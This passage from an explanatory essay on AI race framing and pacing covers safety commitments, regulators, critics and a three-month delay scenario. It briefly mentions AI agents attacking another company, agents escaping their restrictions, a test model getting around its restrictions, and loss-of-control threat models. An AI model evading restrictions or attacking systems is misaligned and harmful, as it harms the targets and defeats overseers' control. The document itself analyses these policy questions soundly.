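The signatories and officials disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is a small start on pacing. Its outside auditors resemble Amodei's embedded evaluators, but it does not promise them the same access as employees, and it sets no danger threshold at which a company must stop.

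### What is binding, and on whom

Except for the policy Anthropic has since replaced, all the measures below were still proposals or voluntary commitments in early December 2026.

| Measure | When it applies | Who judges | Who has agreed to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop | A model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready | Anthropic | Anthropic, until February 2026 |
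| Anthropic's 2026 promise to delay | A model could cause a catastrophe and Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence | At once, until scientists agree and the public supports development | Scientists and the public, by an unspecified method | Individual signatories, but no government |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not specified | Not specified | Individual employees, but no company |
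| Embedded evaluators | All the time | The evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| 14-day wait | After Anthropic trains a new frontier model | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| 60-to-90-day wait | After any frontier company trains a new frontier model | Whoever a future law appoints | Nobody, until a legislature passes it |
| White House accord | During training and deployment | Company staff, outside auditors and board committees | Six companies |

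California's frontier safety law gives some company promises a little legal force. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require anyone to promise a pause. If the law had applied to Anthropic's original promise, Anthropic could still have revised the promise but would have had to explain why.

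Amodei argues that his proposed federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that a company that follows them should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let a federal law override state rules on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier safety, except perhaps on the specific points the federal law covers.

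### Who should set the pace

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but shouldn't be the one to set the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which has since gone ahead. By contrast, Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions", although Basu adds that OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

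In 2023, critics made the opposite complaint, that a pause would help the companies that were behind. Both complaints can be right, because a ban on models more powerful than the leader's lets the other companies catch up, while a limit on everyone's rate of progress tends to keep them in their current order. Anthropic's gain from pacing is therefore a good reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake. The company has also accepted some disadvantages that its rivals have not, including the six-week delay.

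Karpf's argument about evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who has a desk at Anthropic but earns a fifth of what its employees do may eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as they do, the money will probably come from people who have also invested in Anthropic. Karpf compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

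METR's work so far gives each side some support. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts Amodei's appeals with METR's finding that the company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. An evaluator fully controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that finding, but a regulator with legal powers might not have accepted Anthropic's redactions. Amodei agrees that the law should require evaluators, so the dispute is partly about whether voluntary access will lead to such a law or make it seem unnecessary. Karpf doubts that companies should help design the law at all. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

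Conditional pauses face a similar difficulty, since the people who would have to stop can argue that the condition no longer makes sense. Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 promise is the clearest example. Some changes are reasonable, because nobody in 2023 knew exactly which tests would matter, and a rule that can never change may forbid harmless work. An outside judge would help separate reasonable changes from convenient ones, as would a rule that the old condition stays in force until that judge approves a new one.

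Mowshowitz has a more basic doubt about Amodei's hope for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic succeeds by being careful and other companies copy it. Amodei says that when new employees had chosen Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asked them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often became more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to fit in, which would give the other companies a false idea of its importance. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and that the company makes others hurry toward superintelligence too by competing to stay in front. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies' safety practices but also speeds up the field.

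They disagree most about how much careful work can achieve. Amodei thinks that good training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small, so developers mainly need enough time to do them well. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's models, but objects that Amodei asserts without argument that the same approach will work for superintelligence. If it won't, a speed limit only postpones the danger. Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Amodei replies that stopping would give up AI's benefits and let authoritarian states build it first, so his case against stopping depends partly on the race.

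## Other ways to describe competition in AI

In arguing against stopping, Amodei assumes that an authoritarian state could win by building AI first. Critics of race framing disagree about what is wrong with this view. Some think nobody can win, and others think being first matters less than it seems. A third group still sees a competition, but one that rewards something other than speed, and a fourth sees AI as a task that countries share.

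### Races that nobody can win

Tegmark (2024) wrote that "an AGI race is a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, after a congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. He reasons that a system better than people at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very quickly. He argues that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that racing would use up the time researchers need to find out. The country that finished first would lose control along with everyone else. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for fields such as science, healthcare and defense instead.

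If Tegmark is right, mutual restraint is good and every other outcome is equally disastrous. These payoffs would differ from those in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma, because a state would lose nothing by holding back, even if it were certain that its rival would race.

This conclusion is fragile, because it requires control to be hopeless. Suppose the rival will race anyway, and a state that joins has an even chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1 to the state, a rival's safe victory is worth *v*, and losing control is worth 0. If the winner would keep control with probability *p*₀ when the rival works alone and *p*₁ when both race, joining pays when

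*p*₁(1 + *v*)/2 > *p*₀*v*.

If *v* is 0.5, the state gains by joining the race unless its entry cuts the chance of control by at least a third. If the state considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, *v* is 0, and any chance of control is enough reason to race. Tegmark can persuade such a state not to race only by convincing it that control is practically impossible, which developers such as Amodei deny.

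Under Tegmark's approach, legislators would ban AGI and leave other AI alone. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) reports that he wants governments to regulate AGI as they do human cloning and bioweapons. In Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, he predicts that the US and Chinese governments will step in to stop the race. He expects them to then worry that North Korea or another country might build AGI, and to press the rest of the world to sign a moratorium until someone solves the control problem. No government has adopted such a ban, and it would be hard to write because the same model can be both a useful tool and a step towards AGI.

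Holden Karnofsky compares AI development to racing through a minefield. Each developer wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast can set off a mine that endangers them all. In his view, cautious developers have to move slowly enough to avoid causing a disaster, but fast enough that incautious developers' AI systems can't overpower them. They can also demonstrate dangers publicly, make deals or even merge to avoid racing, and share safety methods while guarding their model weights. Once they have AI they can trust, they can use it to defend against untrustworthy systems.

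Any developer can consider itself cautious, and the advice that cautious developers stay strong enough to contain the others can justify a good deal of racing. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, and the company's strategy has much in common with the minefield image. Amodei writes that well-directed AI is likely to be among the best defenses against carelessly built AI. A legislator who accepted the image might fund work to find and publicize dangers, since a warning helps everyone, whoever is ahead.

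### Whether being first decides the outcome

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agrees that the United States and China are competing but thinks Americans are preparing for the wrong contest. American security officials imagine a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the alternative Ding expects, a "diffusion marathon" in which countries spend decades spreading AI through their economies.

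General-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI make a country richer only when businesses of all kinds use them. Long-run growth supports military and political power. In the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding says that the Soviet Union was a leading innovator in electricity, but that by 1970 the United States had adopted it most widely. Even in the United States, productivity rose only four decades after the first electric dynamo, because engineers first had to develop other machines, such as steam turbines.

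Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that China trails the United States by more in spreading new technology than in inventing it. Ding split the indicators in a widely used innovation index into these two groups. China's average world rank for inventing technology was 13.8, close to the American 11.9. For spreading it, for example through links between universities and businesses, China averaged 47.2 and the United States 26.9. Ding advised senators to train more AI workers at community colleges and to fund centers that help small businesses adopt AI. Ding also said that claims that American regulation would let China race ahead "do not hold water".

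Some of this evidence is out of date. In 2023, Ding put Chinese language models years behind American ones, but Finke's more recent estimate is about seven months. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI in factories, ports and hospitals. If so, politicians could treat the marathon as another race that America is losing and oppose safety rules because they slow adoption. Ding acknowledged in the testimony that the argument applies less to military power. The argument also assumes that the benefits of invention arrive slowly. A country whose AI systems do most of its AI research might gain a great deal before its small businesses adopt the technology.

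China has acted on this view more than the United States. Congressional testimony in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) describes Chinese national programs such as "AI Plus", which aim to spread AI across the economy. The American AI Action Plan also calls slow adoption a major bottleneck, but Ding thinks the Trump administration's other policies have hurt adoption much more than the plan helps it.

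Stefka Schmid and colleagues place AI competition between an arms race and an innovation race, and call it a "geopolitical innovation race". *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) summarizes their analysis of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. The governments sometimes write as if one side's gain is another's loss, and sometimes as if everyone can benefit. They also rely on cross-border networks of companies and universities, but play down those links.

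On this description, a government would keep competing for customers and talent while working with rivals on technical standards. PEASEC, the group's research center, notes that opportunities for such cooperation exist but governments rarely use them. The term also has a weakness as a replacement for race framing. It keeps the word "race" and defines the contest as one for technological supremacy, so a politician could use it to argue for speed with little change to the rest of the argument.

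Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the 2023 pause letter, doubt that there is a single AI race. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies in particular industries race to cut safety when others bear the consequences of accidents, as steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies did. They argue that these races end once regulation makes the companies bear those consequences themselves.

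The main modern example of safety helping companies compete is self-driving cars. Cruise expanded aggressively, lost its license and fell behind Waymo, which had been more careful. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety helped to cause these results, though a handful of companies is too few to prove it. Their counterexample is social media. Researchers still dispute how much harm its algorithms do, so companies seldom face consequences for that harm, and TikTok has pushed its competitors into relying more heavily on recommendations.

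The same reasoning applies to countries. An accident caused by careless use of AI mostly hurts people nearby, so a government has its own reasons to prevent it. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, which met a backlash from people who feared local accidents. A legislator persuaded by this would regulate the use of AI separately in each industry, through inspections, standards and liability. They would also strengthen society's defenses instead of trying to limit who can build powerful models. Most high-risk industries already have safety rules that apply with or without AI. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that regulators should give AI the same cost-benefit analysis they give every other technology.

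Narayanan and Kapoor set military AI aside and call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. Their argument therefore applies better to AI in hospitals and cars than to frontier training. In 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, and they could as easily have attacked a company in another country. Transport and medical regulators would not have been monitoring those agents.

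### Competing for something other than speed

Amodei wants companies to compete on safety in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces", such as competition for staff and customers, to spread them. He says it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

A company that took this seriously would publish its safety methods instead of keeping them as trade secrets. Legislators could help by requiring safety reports in a common format, so customers could compare companies. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which is the clearest sign that the approach can work. Altman called the idea of admitting them "great", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But rivals can also lower each other's standards. OpenAI's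 rules let it relax some requirements in response to a less careful rival, and Anthropic cited its rivals' progress when it weakened its promise to stop.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic makes others hurry by competing to stay in front. This objection applies to any race to the top, because the leading company has the most influence. Amodei calls this "a real tension". He answers that the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for its mission. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, despite many mistakes, and he now also wants speed limits.

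Examples of restraint don't fully answer the objection, because Anthropic may have both improved other companies' practices and brought dangerous AI closer. Amodei doesn't estimate either effect. His support for speed limits suggests he no longer expects good examples to be enough.

In an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Nick Reese, a former technology policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, asks what would happen if people judged AI the way they judge airlines. People consider airlines successful if they are on time and "haven't had a crash in who knows how long". An AI company would then advertise its safety record before its test scores. A legislator could create an independent body to investigate AI accidents and publish each company's record, as governments do for aviation.

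The comparison with aviation works poorly for the worst disasters. If something has not happened in *n* years, and its rate is constant, we can rule out only rates above about 3/*n* a year with 95 percent confidence. Five years without an AI catastrophe would therefore be consistent with a rate of 0.6 a year, or a 45 percent chance of at least one in the next year. Airline safety records are much more informative because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, in aircraft that change slowly. An AI safety record would have to include smaller failures, such as agents escaping their restrictions. California's frontier safety law goes part of the way by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. However, a company that loses customers with each report has a reason not to look hard for incidents. Aviation regulators reduce this problem by letting pilots report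 near misses confidentially.

Governments could change their own measures of success too. A July 2026 paper from RAND describes national competition as a pentathlon, with contests to develop AGI, gain military power, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the global AI market and manage risk. This makes safety one of the things countries compete on, though a government could still neglect it to win the other four contests. In 2023, the London think tank Chatham House suggested judging countries by qualities such as a free press, the rule of law and economic equality, which help them use AI for the common good. It also criticized existing AI rankings, one of which gives a national AI strategy the same weight as the share of people who use the internet.

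### AI as a shared task

In the same 2018 paper that warned of three dangers in AI races and talk about them, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed other ways to talk about AI. Leaders could present it as a way to solve problems that all countries face, and point out that countries will need to cooperate on safety as AI enters systems that people's lives depend on. In a later paper with researchers in Britain and China, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between cultures. Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance* reports the paper's conclusion that a global agreement on regulating AI is achievable.

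In *Ending the AI Race*, the legal scholar Tiffany Li (2025) applies the idea of a shared task to regulators, presenting their collaboration as a "critical counter-narrative". Regulators could develop tests together and warn one another about faults. Collaboration would also weaken the common argument that AI laws help a rival country catch up, because a rule that delays American and Chinese companies equally helps neither country do so.

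Others expect agreement on a smaller scale. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that Western policymakers who look only at the US–China contest miss many forums where countries already use AI on the same problems without insisting on identical rules. *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) suggests that policymakers would ideally learn to understand one another's national stories, but recommends a more practical alternative, which is to look for narrow technical areas where countries need the same thing.

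Governments and scientists have taken some steps of this kind. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* also points to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists from both countries discuss extreme risks. But China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes how cooperation between the two governments has collapsed, while joint research has survived but can't replace it. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 is an exception to this collapse and fits the narrow approach.

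People who talk about a shared task can underestimate conflicts of interest. Both governments may want to prevent accidents and still disagree about who may buy advanced chips or inspect data centers. A legislator would have to decide which information to share, since a method for testing whether a model can attack computer networks might also help someone carry out such an attack.

### A three-month delay under four descriptions

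Suppose a company has finished a frontier model that sometimes gets around its restrictions in tests. Its staff need three months to find and fix the cause, and a rival plans to release a similar model in two. An executive who sees AI competition as a race would be tempted to release the model now and fix it later, because waiting would let the rival release its model a month earlier.

An executive who sees AI competition as a minefield would ask where the danger is. Delaying the public release does little good if the company's own agents keep using the model for those three months, so the company would restrict internal use as well. It would also consider how careful the rival is. If the rival's model is likely to have weak safeguards, the company might give a restricted version of its own model to people who defend computer networks, unless the fault makes that too dangerous.

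Three months is a very short part of the marathon Ding describes, about 0.6 percent of it if AI takes four decades to raise productivity, as electricity did. A government that accepts this description would have little reason to press for an early release and good reason to allow the delay, especially if a serious failure could make hospitals and factories avoid AI for years. The company would have only a weak reason to choose the delay, because it needs revenue this year.

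A company in a race to the top would delay the release and publish its test, so that customers and journalists could ask whether the rival's model passes. If the rival then found the same fault and delayed too, the first company might not fall behind. If customers didn't care about the test, the first company would lose three months of sales and fall a month behind. Its decision would depend on whether outsiders could understand the test and whether the rival could run it.

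A company that treated safety as a shared task would privately warn both its rival and the government about the fault. The companies might repair it faster together, and an outside evaluator could check both models before release. Competition law makes it risky for them to agree on release dates, but they could still exchange warnings. According to an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, Altman made a similar point about safety in general, saying that OpenAI did not have to wait for new legislation or an antitrust exemption.

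### Whether new words change incentives

The company in this example loses the same sales during a delay whatever its executives call the competition. Skeptics can reasonably argue that new descriptions will change little as long as investors, customers and armed forces still reward whoever is ahead.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the skeptics would be right, because even complete trust in the rival gives nobody a selfish reason to hold back. In a trust dilemma, each side's incentive to hold back depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Babic and Wong (2026) call the "AI race" a misnomer and prefer to describe the situation as a stag hunt, which has the same structure as a trust dilemma. Hunters who cooperate can catch a stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for a hare.

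With the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a state that thinks its rival is 40 percent likely to hold back expects 2.2 from holding back and 2.4 from racing. If that likelihood rises to 60 percent, it expects 2.8 from holding back and 2.6 from racing, so its best choice switches to holding back even though the payoffs are the same. A rise from 10 to 30 percent would still leave racing as the best choice, so a friendlier description matters most when the two sides are already close to trusting each other.

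Descriptions can also change the payoffs themselves by leading to new laws. If legislators come to see AI accidents the way they see plane crashes, they may make companies pay for them, which would make releasing a faulty model less profitable. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, argues that the stories policymakers believe about AI determine what they regulate, which makes the choice of story "a form of governance". Schmid and colleagues write that nationalist talk of a race is meant to create reality as well as describe it.

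Boine relies on case studies and Schmid and colleagues on strategy papers, so neither can easily separate the effect of a framing from the interests of the people who use it. The survey experiments help little with this problem. Of the messages they tested, the closest to framing AI as a shared task was an appeal to use AI for the good of all, and it barely changed people's answers.

What a company says also proves little, since it can call safety a shared task while secretly training its next model. Rivals have more reason to believe restraint that requires a sacrifice and that they can verify. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was more convincing than a new metaphor, but Anthropic kept training.
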